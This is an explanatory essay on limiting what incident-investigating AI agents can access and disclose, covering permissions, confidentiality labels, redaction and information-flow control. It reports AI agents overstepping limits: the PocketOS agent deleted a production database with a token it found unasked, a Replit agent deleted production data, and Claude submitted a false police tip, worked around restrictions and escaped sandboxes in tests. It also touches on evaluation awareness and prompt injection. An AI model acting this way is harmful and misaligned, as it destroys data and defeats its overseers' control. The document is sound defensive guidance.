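The last row of the table describes a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy named in 1988. His example was an incident with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

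A *confused deputy* is a program that someone gets to use permissions they lack themselves. Root-cause agents are prone to this because they have wide access and tend to follow the instructions in tickets. Suppose a contractor who can file tickets but can't read the payroll database reports that a manager's payslip shows the wrong total. The agent queries the database, finds a rounding error, and posts its evidence to the ticket, including the manager's salary. Every query was within the agent's permissions, but the contractor now knows a salary that the company meant to keep private.

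The contractor may have had no bad intentions. A deputy can be confused by prompt injection, in which someone plants text to steer the agent, but also by an honest bug report. Misuse of wide permissions doesn't always involve a confused deputy. An agent that deletes something on its own initiative had too many permissions, but nobody gained the use of permissions they lacked.

The usual remedy is to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's. In the payroll case, the agent could then have told the requester only that the fault was probably in data they were not allowed to see. This check greatly limits what the agent can diagnose, because many bug reports come from customers, who have no access to internal systems. A company can instead let the agent read widely and restrict where it posts the result, which requires sensitivity labels on the data.

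### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's account of how the company lost its production database, which its customers were using. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to Friday, April 24, 2026, which matches the days Crane mentions.

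The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it found credentials that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Then it sent a single request to Railway's application programming interface (API), through which programs give Railway instructions. The request deleted the volume, which contained the production database, in nine seconds.

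On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

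Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* followed Crane's first post and reported that the deletion had also wiped the backups. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, says that the company recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. According to Botcrawl, Crane later confirmed the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore smaller than the early reports suggested, though the deletion still caused a weekend of disruption.

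Crane and Railway still disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. Crane says that Railway's tokens have no scopes, so each one can do everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and even one environment within it. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, and Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating it made the narrower choices hard to see.

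Both descriptions can be largely right, because the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, while Crane wanted limits on what a token can do there. A token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its services, presumably including the live ones, and Abdelwahab does not describe a production token that could change domains without also being able to delete volumes. Railway does offer more detailed permissions through OAuth, but these are for outside applications that act for a user.

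The request was technically authorised. Railway's API verified that the token was valid and permitted the deletion, then carried it out, as it would have for a deployment script. According to Abdelwahab, the API had relied on its callers to know what they were doing. A person who types a deletion command knows why, but an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift.

Railway has since changed its API so that deleted volumes remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already were. This is a good remedy because it works whatever caused the mistake, and nobody has to predict which token an agent will find. However, it works only for actions that a company can reverse, which excludes disclosures such as an agent posting someone's salary to a ticket.

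In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, deleted production data while working in development. Replit's chief executive called this unacceptable and announced automatic separation between development and production databases (Fortune, 2025). At both companies, the agent was working on a copy but could reach the original. Amazon, too, blamed badly configured access, rather than the AI, for an AWS interruption in December 2025.

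### Why nobody can write the list in advance

An administrator can list the permissions that a payroll program needs because it does the same job every month. Nobody can list in advance what an investigation will need, because the result of each query determines the next one. In Anthropic's New Year's Eve incident, the evidence of fraud was in the records of the accounts sending the requests. Permissions based only on the alert would have covered the image-processing logs and code, where Claude could have found the bug but not the fraud.

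Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat least privilege for AI agents as an unsolved problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they ask companies how to establish it when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Permissions that are too narrow can also lead an agent to a wrong diagnosis that looks well supported. Some systems answer a forbidden query with an error message, but others leave out the records that the requester may not see. The agent can mistake that gap for evidence that nothing went wrong there. Any company that restricts its agent therefore needs Diviner's rule about checking a query's permissions before trusting an empty result.

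An agent that is refused access can also look for a way around the refusal, as one did at PocketOS when it encountered mismatched credentials. It helps to give the agent a legitimate alternative, such as a tool that asks the on-call engineer for access to a named resource and states the reason. The other routes still need to be secured, since an agent may try them anyway.

### Narrowing access, and what it costs

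According to Somarouthu, the Kiro team gives every unattended session a read-only role from a fixed list of permitted roles, and a request for administrator privileges returns an error. This hardly limits the investigation, because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads, and the team can put separate controls on the rest.

Read-only access is less safe than it sounds. The payroll agent did its harm only by reading and reporting. At PocketOS, reading one file gave the agent the power to delete a database. An agent that can read the places where people keep tokens can, in practice, do whatever those tokens allow. A read-only role therefore protects a system only if the company has moved its credentials out of the files and logs the agent can search, which may take months in an old codebase. Large searches can also slow down a database that is already under strain.

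Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from forgotten tokens. The Kiro team creates each credential for one session. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses quickly expiring tokens and stores none on the user's machine. If PocketOS's token had expired an hour after it was created, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But expiry doesn't prevent mistakes made with a valid token, and even a five-minute lifetime is long compared with the nine seconds the PocketOS incident took. A company also needs a service to issue the credentials, and if that service is part of the outage, the agent can't investigate.

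Kiro's credentials are also limited by task. Before making any calls in a session, the agent declares its task and receives a credential that covers only the APIs the task needs. For example, a credential for investigating slow responses does not cover billing. Because the agent writes the declaration, it could request too much access by mistake, but the fixed list of roles would still limit it to read access.

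An agent's permissions can widen in phases, starting with the failing service's telemetry and extending to other systems when the investigation gives a reason to look there. Deciding what counts as a reason is difficult. Requiring a person to approve every extension takes away much of the agent's speed advantage, and a tired engineer may approve requests without reading them, but the phases restrict nothing if software approves every request. A workable compromise is to grant access to ordinary logs automatically and require a person's approval for access to customer data and for any change to a system.

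A company can also use one identity for investigating and another for changing code. The investigating agent can read widely but can't edit anything, and the agent that makes changes can edit one repository but can't search the logs. If an outsider plants a log line that misleads the investigating agent, that agent can still write a bad repair plan but can't carry it out. This arrangement suits the published AWS example, which already has separate agents for the two jobs. The drawback is that the agent making the change can't check the plan against the evidence.

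### The label printer, phase by phase

To see how these measures fit together, suppose the label printer is crashing because a web form has stopped saving addresses. The permissions could be divided as follows.

| Phase | Resource | Permission | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert fires | The label printer's logs and metrics | Read the last 24 hours | Investigator |
| The agent tests likely causes | Code and recent releases of the printer, the order service and the web form | Read | Investigator |
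| The agent traces the missing addresses | Order records | Read the order number, where the order came from and whether it has an address, for one hour, after the on-call engineer approves | Investigator |
| The agent reports | The ticket for this incident | Add comments, but not close the ticket | Investigator |
| The agent writes a repair | The web form's repository | Write to one new branch and open a pull request | Changer |
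| The repair goes live | The main version and the running service | Merge and deploy | An engineer |
| The agent checks the result | The daily count of orders without an address | Read for two weeks | Investigator |

Someone planning the agent's permissions from the crash report would not have included the order records. Without those records, the agent would have seen only a missing value and a line of code that couldn't handle it, and would probably have proposed the null check that suppresses the crash. With unrestricted access, it would have found the web form, but it could also have copied customers' home addresses into the ticket. The agent only needs to know whether an address exists, so someone has to build a restricted view that shows this without revealing the address, ideally before the incident.

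The agent that changes the code cannot access real orders, so it must test its repair on an invented one. This is good practice, but it makes some faults harder to reproduce. For example, if the web form fails only on addresses with an unusual character, the invented order must contain that character, and the investigator must find and report it without seeing full addresses.

Something also has to trigger the move from one phase to the next. LaunchDarkly uses the status of a Jira ticket, which works as a control only if the investigating agent can't set the status that starts the repair. Otherwise, the agent can give itself wider permissions. Likewise, if a file or message unlocks a later phase, the identity that gains wider permissions should not be able to write it.

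### Instructions and permission boundaries

A *permission boundary* is a check outside the model that blocks a forbidden request whatever the model writes, while an instruction is text in the model's input telling it not to make the request. An engineer can find out which one protects a system by trying the forbidden action with the agent's credentials. If the action succeeds, the system is protected only by an instruction.

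The PocketOS agent had instructions, and when Crane asked it to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken, which many people shared as a confession. A model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of why it acted, especially when an angry user has asked for one. The rule the agent quoted is more informative. It banned destructive commands in git, the software that keeps a repository's history, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so the rule didn't literally cover the deletion, though any engineer would have understood what it was meant to prevent. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be in the API and the tokens.

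Anthropic's own testing had a similar gap. The company asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". On July 18, 2026, the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from an invented witness.

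Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police in October, and the police called the delay unacceptable. A longer list of prohibitions might have prevented this tip, but it would still have covered only the actions someone had thought to prohibit. A browser that blocks all form submissions would have stopped the tip even if nobody had foreseen that an agent might send one in a murder inquiry.

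The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. It describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise complete a task. In the police case, however, Anthropic thinks the model was just producing example content.

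Persistence is a particular concern for root-cause agents because it is much of what makes them useful. An engineer wants the agent to try another log when the first is empty, but the model may treat a forbidden log as a similar obstacle to a missing one.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected. The report is therefore evidence that such actions happen, but not of how often. Although Anthropic trains the model itself, it responded by restricting access rather than relying on better instructions. It disconnected all its internal evaluations from the live internet until it can confirm that its monitoring catches this behaviour, and acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough.

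The agent's environment also has to enforce the access limits that the documentation describes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

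Anthropic tests how often agents escape a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, by weakening it and leaving something outside that would help with the task. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, report that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less likely to escape in controlled tests.

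The models are improving, but a company still can't rely on them not to misuse production credentials. The rate of misuse should be lower in ordinary work, because Anthropic designed these scenarios to provoke it more than most investigations would. But even a 1% rate would mean two or three cases a month for the Kiro team, which runs 250 investigations in that time.

Tests like these may also understate the problem, because Claude Mythos 5.2 often treats a situation as a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic ran an automated audit and found that a suspicion of being tested seemed to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of the transcripts. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether the suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it makes the model more careful,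 an agent that believes an outage is real may be less careful than the tests suggest.

Instructions are still worth writing. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. Instructions can also express rules that a permission system can't, such as "make no changes if the plan is ambiguous". A company can sensibly use instructions to make bad requests rare and boundaries to block the requests that must not succeed even once.

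### What the products and the standards offer

Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent separates the agent's run mode from its permissions. The run mode determines whether the agent asks before it acts. Its permissions come from its *managed identity*, an Azure identity that belongs to the agent and has no password for anyone to copy into a file. A customer can give that identity read-only or more powerful roles. With a read-only role, the agent can't restart anything even in autonomous mode, whereas a powerful role lets it do so in review mode once a user approves. If the agent lacks a permission for a proposed action, it can ask a signed-in user to authorize the action with their own permissions, so the product uses both its own authority and delegated authority.

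Administrators of AWS's DevOps Agent set up an "agent space" that defines which accounts and tools the agent may use. The agent enters each account through a role that the customer controls, so the customer's administrators can inspect and narrow that role as they would any other. Customers must decide for themselves how narrow the role should be.

NIST is trying to establish common practice across such products. Booth and colleagues propose a project that would apply existing standards to agents inside companies. One possible case is software development and deployment. The project would first enable access systems to distinguish an agent's identity from a person's, which they can't do when an agent uses a person's login.

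The candidate standards cover different parts of the problem. The label printer's investigating agent could get its identity from SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic proof of who they are. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across many systems, could create that identity in each system and later remove it. OAuth tokens would carry the agent's permissions, and OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, would identify the engineer who approved access to the order records. The Model Context Protocol already uses OAuth for authorisation. Next Generation Access Control, another candidate, is the closest match for permissions that widen by phase, because it bases decisions on attributes of users and resources and can change its policies in response to events.

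The work is at an early stage. NIST accepted comments until April 2, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. The work would eventually produce a practical guide with example implementations. The first project would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not cover a supplier's agent that asks a company's agent for its logs.

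Booth and colleagues also point out that an agent may have permission to read several sources separately, but an answer that combines them may be more sensitive than any one of them. For example, door-access logs and error logs might each be harmless to share among engineers, but an incident report that joins them could reveal which employee was in the building when a mistake happened. Better tokens would not solve this problem, because each system checks only the request it receives and cannot detect that the combination needs more protection.

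## Data classification: how sensitive the inputs are and where the output may go

The agent that posted a manager's salary to a contractor's ticket had permission to read the payroll database and to comment on the ticket, but no rule governed whether it could put payroll data in a comment. Data classification can supply that rule. Classifying data means sorting it by the harm its disclosure would do and attaching a *confidentiality label*, which shows who may see it.

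A permission describes an actor, for example "this agent may read the payroll database". A label describes data, for example "only payroll staff may see this salary", and it should still apply after the agent has copied the salary somewhere else. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, separated the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, and argued that a practical system has to control both. (An integrity label is something else: it marks how far data may be trusted to steer a decision. A public bug report needs no secrecy and deserves little trust.)

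Many companies sort data into a few levels, such as public, internal and confidential. A list of permitted readers is more precise but takes more work to maintain.

### What an investigation turns up

| Kind of data | Where a root-cause agent finds it | What disclosure can do |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Logs, settings files, old tickets | Anyone who reads a token can use it until someone revokes it |
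| Personal data | Email addresses, account numbers, locations | It exposes people, who can't replace a home address as easily as a password |
| Customer content | Files and messages inside a failed request | It breaks a promise to the customer, often about material the company has never looked at |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Crash reports, security tickets, the agent's own diagnosis | It tells an attacker how to get in |
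| Trade secrets | Source code, pricing rules, designs | It helps a competitor and can end legal protection |
| Export-controlled technical data | Designs and test results for certain products | It can break the law if the data reaches the wrong country or person |

Vulnerabilities are unusual because the agent's output can be more sensitive than anything it read. Every engineer may be allowed to read the login service's code and crash log, but a finding that explains how anyone can crash the service with a particular request needs a stricter label than either. The finding needs that label only until the repair is live, so someone has to lower it afterwards.

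### Why logs carry labels that are too low

Companies tend to label a log by the system that writes it. A payment service's log, for example, is labelled "internal" because it is supposed to hold error messages, and nobody checks whether it holds anything else.

In *Is Your Private Information Logged?*, Chen, Deo and colleagues (2026) ran 83 popular Android apps on a phone with a known test user and searched the logs for details of that user and phone. They found some in the logs of 35 apps, and of 51 of the 78 newer versions they could run. These totals overstate the problem, because 54% of the hits in the older versions and 86% in the newer ones were only the phone's make or model. In the newer versions, hits on the user's email address fell from 94 to 7, but hits on the user's name rose from 3 to 82. The search could find only details the researchers knew to look for, so the logs may have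 held more.

Chen and colleagues think most developers don't know they are logging personal data. A developer who writes "log the server's reply" sees only a variable name, but the reply may be a long block of structured data that contains a customer's name. Templates cause the same problem. One routine reported every failed synchronisation by printing a description of the job that included the user's email address.

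Software that tries to hide secrets can also fail to do so. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 101 security problems in the logging code of 63 open-source projects. In 20 of them the code logged credentials, and in 43 it masked sensitive data badly or not at all. If an administrator misspelled the name of a password setting in Kafka, a widely used messaging system, Kafka logged a warning that it didn't recognise the setting and included the password in plain text. An agent investigating the failed connection would find the password in the same line that explains the failure. These cases come from bug reports, so they show what kinds of mistake occur but not how common each kind is.

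Secrets also spread well beyond logs. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34%. GitGuardian sells software that detects secrets, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. It also found that 28% of incidents start entirely outside repositories, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where root-cause agents both read and post. More than 64% of credentials that worked in 2022 still worked when GitGuardian retested them in January 2026, so an agent that reads a four-year-old ticket may well find a usable key in it.

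### The rule for combined data

An output takes the strictest label among its inputs and may go only where that label allows. For example, an answer that draws on an internal runbook and a confidential log is confidential.

Denning's model states this exactly. It has a set of security classes, a flow relation and a combining operator. "A → B" means that information of class A may flow into a place of class B. "A ⊕ B" is the class of anything computed from both an A and a B. A value computed from inputs of classes A₁ to Aₙ may go into a place of class B only if

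A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

The operator ⊕ must return the *least upper bound*, the least strict class into which both inputs may flow. If it returned a laxer class, a program might be able to write a + b to a place where it could not write a, and could then copy a there by setting b to zero. If A → B and B → C are permitted, A → C must be permitted too. Otherwise a program could do in two permitted steps what it may not do in one. Under these conditions, with a finite set of classes and a lowest class that may flow anywhere, the classes form a mathematical structure called a lattice.

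"Strictest" applies only when the labels can all be ranked from least to most strict. Medical and financial records may have different labels, neither stricter than the other, and a report that uses both may go only to a place cleared for both. When the labels are lists of permitted readers, ⊕ is the overlap between the lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

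The lattice can give too low a label to information that is more sensitive in combination than in its separate parts. By the least-upper-bound property, anyone who may receive two pieces of information separately may also receive them combined. Denning points out that a database can control names, salaries and name-salary pairs separately, which keeps the pairs from someone cleared only for names. But in the earlier example of door-access logs and error logs, every engineer may read both, so the rule lets every engineer read the report that reveals who was in the building. The agent's diagnosis of a vulnerability gets too low a label for the same reason. Someone has to notice such outputs and raise their labels by hand, or write a rule that raises them.

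### A customer log, a runbook and a bug report

Suppose customers complain in a public bug tracker that they can't log in after changing their email address. An agent reads one of these complaints, an internal runbook, and a log line that contains a customer's email address and a working login token. It then prepares a pull request in a repository that every employee can read.

| Input | Who may read it |
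|---|---|
| The token in the log line | The login service only |
| The email address in the log line | The login team and customer support |
| The rest of the log line | All employees |
| The runbook | All employees |
| The bug report | Anyone |

If the agent reads everything, no reader is on all five lists, so nobody may see the pull request. That result is useless, but it points to a real fault in the log, which should never have contained the token. An engineer should revoke the token.

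If software removes the token before the agent reads the line, the overlap becomes the login team and customer support. The agent may then post its findings to a ticket that only those people can read, but it still isn't allowed to open the pull request, because all employees would see it. If the software also replaces the email address with a placeholder, the overlap grows to all employees and the agent may open the pull request. The pull request still could not go into a public repository, because only employees may read the runbook.

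In the first two versions, the rule would block the repair even if it were a single line of code with no customer details in it, because the software can't tell from the labels which inputs shaped the model's answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes precise labelling of model output as an open problem, so for now a careful system has to assume that every input influenced the output.

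The version that works also depends on someone's decision that the redaction software was good enough to justify a lower label for the line with placeholders. That line still comes from the original line, so by Denning's rule it should keep the original label. How safe the lower label is depends on what the software misses.

### Five routes out

Checking the finished pull request is too late to protect some of the data. Unless the company runs the model on its own machines, every log line the agent reads goes to the *model provider* before the agent writes anything. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Redacting Personal Data* that the same text often ends up in the company's application logs and in the recordings of prompts that engineers keep for debugging. The provider therefore has to be on the list of permitted readers, and the recordings need the same label as the data in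 them.

The text of a pull request is hard to remove. A repository keeps earlier versions of its files, so a customer's address stays in the history even after someone deletes it in a later change. If the company publishes the code years later, it may publish the history too.

*Test fixtures*, the sample inputs that automatic tests use, are probably the easiest place to overlook a leak. The quickest way to reproduce a crash is to copy the request that caused it, and a reviewer who sees a realistic order from a "Maria Lindgren" has no way to know whether she is real. If she is, everyone who downloads the code gets her address. GitGuardian found that commits made with AI assistance leaked secrets at twice the usual rate.

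The audience for *chat messages* can change after the agent has posted them. Software can compare a channel's members with the label when a message is sent, but people who join later can often read old messages. An agent can avoid this by posting a link to a restricted ticket, because the ticket system checks each reader's access when they open it.

The last route is the *agent's memory*, the notes it keeps for later investigations. Rachleff and colleagues present shared context as an advantage of running Devin in the cloud, because what it learns about an old system can help the whole organisation and engineers don't each have to explain the system again. This is useful, but it can also bypass the company's access rules by passing on information from a restricted system to people who aren't allowed to see it.

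Suppose the security team asks an agent to investigate strange logins. The agent finds that the login service accepts expired tokens and stores a note: "If old sessions stay open, check token expiry, which the service ignores." Two days later, someone in marketing asks the same agent why a test account won't log out. The agent retrieves the note and explains the vulnerability. Every query was permitted, but the marketing department now has the security team's findings, which nobody gave it access to.

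Giving each team's agent a separate memory prevents this but loses most of the benefit. Denning discussed an early form of the problem, a service program that works for several customers. The usual solution was to erase everything the program had stored after each job, but Denning suggested letting it keep whatever was not confidential. For an agent, that means storing each note with a label that covers everything the agent had read when it wrote the note, and retrieving the note only for people the label permits. *SPA* (2026) describes a design that carries labels from one request to the next. If the agent sends restricted text to a second model, the output, such as a summary, keeps the text's label.

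Labelled memory is safe but may not be very useful. A harmless lesson such as "check the cache before asking for more servers" gets a strict label if the agent learned it while reading customer records. If an agent periodically merges its notes into one summary, almost nobody is allowed to read the result.

### Redaction before the agent reads

The simplest remedy is to remove sensitive values from the text before it reaches the model. This protects all five routes, provided the software finds the values.

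Yashwant and colleagues compared four ways to find personal data. One used only regular expressions, which are patterns for text with a predictable shape, such as phone numbers. It found 88.9% of the 900 personal details in 100 invented CVs and missed only referees' names, because an unfamiliar name has no predictable shape. The other three added a language model trained to recognise names, and they found all 900. They typically took between 13 and 38 milliseconds, while a typical call to a large language model took about nine seconds, so the delay is no reason to leave out redaction. However, the perfect scores are weak evidence of how well these designs would work on logs, because all the CVs followed one layout and drew on ten first names, ten surnames and five referees.

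*SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that found 99.5% of the sensitive values in real logs after extra training on 100 samples from the system in question. If a log contained 10,000 sensitive values and the detected ones were removed, an agent would still see about 50. A company may be able to tolerate exposing 50 network addresses but not one administrator's token, as PocketOS discovered, so it should also revoke any credential that turns up in a log.

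Aghili and colleagues count network addresses, port numbers, file paths and configuration details as sensitive, but an agent needs these to diagnose a service that is calling the wrong port. Software can protect them with *reversible placeholders*, replacing each value with a numbered token, such as PORT_1, and keeping a table that maps the tokens back. The agent can then find the mismatch by seeing that one program calls PORT_1 while the other listens on PORT_2, and the software restores the real numbers in the repair. But a placeholder preserves only whether two values are the same. If a web form fails on addresses that contain an unusual character, ADDRESS_1 hides the cause. The matching can also fail. In the scheme that Yashwant and colleagues tested, "Andre Kowalczyk" and a later "Andre" got different numbers, so a model could mistake one person for two.

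Redaction can make a model less accurate, but *Redakto* (2026) reports that redacted texts from several fields stayed about as useful to a model in most cases. *LogSieve* (2026) is closer to root-cause work, although it aimed to save computing rather than protect privacy. It removed 40% of the text from build logs, and GPT-4o put the failure in the same category as before in 16 of 20 cases. A missing line can change a diagnosis, as the other four cases suggest, but 20 cases are too few for a reliable rate.

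Vehicle logs are harder to handle. At RV Tech, Devin takes the vehicle identifier from customers' reports, and a carmaker can usually use it to look up the owner. A placeholder can replace the identifier if ordinary software, outside the model, swaps the real one back in when it fetches the logs.

The times are harder to handle, because a series of times and places can show where someone sleeps and works even after the identifier is removed. Details that can identify someone when combined, even if none does so alone, are called *quasi-identifiers*. Aghili and colleagues cite a well-known finding that postal code, date of birth and sex together can single out more than 86% of people in the United States. Software could shift all of a vehicle's times by the same random amount, which preserves the order of events and the gaps between them. The agent could still find that a battery warning came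 four seconds before a screen went dark, but not that both followed a server update at 14:05. If the agent needs the real times, it is better to drop the locations. If it needs both, the logs should keep a strict label regardless of what the redaction software has removed.

### Tracking labels inside the agent

Redaction has to recognise every secret, whereas *information-flow control* only needs the source to carry the right label, because software then applies Denning's rule to everything the agent does with the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built such a system, FIDES, at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

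In FIDES, each tool result has labels, sometimes a separate one for each field. The agent's working text has a label too. If a new result would make that label more restrictive, the software can store the result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to a tool. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a second, isolated model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another labelled variable. Before any tool sends data out, ordinary code checks that every recipient is on the data's list of readers, and the model can't override this check.

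Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded, but none did with the policy checks on. The checks also meant that agents completed fewer tasks. In a simulated Slack workspace, the ordinary agent completed 93.3% of tasks without checks and 20% with them, while FIDES completed 47.6% with them. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with checks, because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, did better, and today's models would probably do better still.

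These results are better evidence about manipulation than about secrecy. In the experiments, the software hid data because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential, and none of the tasks was an incident investigation. FIDES also controls only direct flows. If an agent alerts the fraud team whenever a customer's record contains a certain flag, anyone who sees the alert learns that the record contains the flag, even though the agent never copied it. Blocking such leaks would mean barring the agent from almost any visible action after it reads something secret.

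When an action fails the check, the agent can ask a person to approve it. Microsoft's next version, PRUDENTIA, asks less often. It tells the model what the labels and rules are so that the model can plan around them. For example, an agent that knows it may not post customer data to a public channel can choose the private ticket from the start. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals on average over the whole set of tasks, against 36.8 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

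### When everything becomes secret

The usual objection to strict propagation is that it makes the labels useless. An agent that reads one confidential record is labeled confidential for the rest of the session, and so is everything it writes in that time. Other agents that read its output get the same label. Researchers call this *label creep*, and it can lead a company to mark every pull request secret and then ignore the marks.

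In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how far good design can slow label creep. They simulated groups of agents working through tasks of up to 20 steps, without real language models, and counted the steps that introduced a high label or ran under one. Passing messages through a central coordinator made creep worse, because the coordinator picked up every label that went through it. Direct connections reduced creep but left more connections to monitor. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents lowered the count in every arrangement, which is another reason to separate the agent that searches customer records from the agent that edits code. Even the ideal arrangement left many steps under a high label. Some creep was inevitable because the simulation assumed that agents keep every label they pick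 up and that nobody may lower one.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) offers a partial solution. A main agent can hand a sensitive question to a sub-agent and receive a sealed result. The main agent's sensitivity label rises only if it opens the result, so it can continue other work at its current label while the result stays sealed.

Some information eventually has to be released, and deliberately lowering its label to allow this is called *declassification*. An engineer who tells a customer "we fixed the bug that affected your account" has declassified information, and a company that forbids declassification altogether can't repair anything whose evidence is confidential. Careful systems therefore have rules for what may be released, who may release it, where it may go and when.

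*Agent libOS* (2026) describes an unusually narrow form of approval for releasing data. Each approval covers one actor, one destination and one exact text, and works once. If an agent gets approval for a paragraph and then adds a log excerpt, it needs a new approval. The system does not control what the recipient does with the text afterwards. PRUDENTIA asks people about individual actions. Kolluri and colleagues decided against having it ask people to lower the label on a whole piece of data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. I expect the narrow approvals in *Agent libOS* to be safer but more tiring to use, since a person has to read something for every release.

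With FIDES, a company can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no or picking from a fixed list, and set a standing rule that releases these answers because they reveal so little. In the label-printer case, the agent that writes the repair could learn that the web form fails on addresses containing "ł" without seeing any addresses. The company would have to limit the number of questions, however, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one customer out of a million.

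### Legal duties

The company can't choose every label freely, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. Aghili and colleagues note that this includes a network address if the company can link it to someone. The regulation's principle of *data minimisation* limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. This is hard to apply when nobody can predict what data an investigation will need, but "the agent might need it" is a weak reason to open a whole customer database. The restricted view of the order records in the label-printer example is close to what the principle requires.

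The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep personal data and, in many cases, gives people the right to have it erased. A customer's order can remain in a test fixture after the account is deleted, so erasing the customer's data means deleting the copies in the fixture, the chat message and the agent's note too. Reversible placeholders don't remove these duties, because the text is still personal data for a company that holds the table mapping them back. If the model provider processes the data on the company's behalf, the two need a contract that says what the provider may do with the data. Sending it outside the EU brings further conditions.

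In the EU and the United States, the law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. That is harder to show if an agent has posted a pricing formula to a channel full of outside contractors. Export controls can be even stricter: under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the same US office. A label for such data therefore has to cover readers' nationality and the location of servers, which a list of permitted teams or job titles does not.

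## Trust in inputs: logs and bug reports that outsiders can write

An *integrity label* specifies how far a root-cause agent may rely on a piece of data when deciding what to do, based on who could have written it. It is separate from a confidentiality label, which specifies who may read the data.

The two labels are independent, and an ordinary investigation can turn up all four combinations.

| | Harmless to disclose | Harmful to disclose |
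|---|---|---|
| Safe to rely on | The company's published list of releases | The secret key that signs those releases |
| Unsafe to rely on | A bug report in a public tracker | A customer's private complaint to support |

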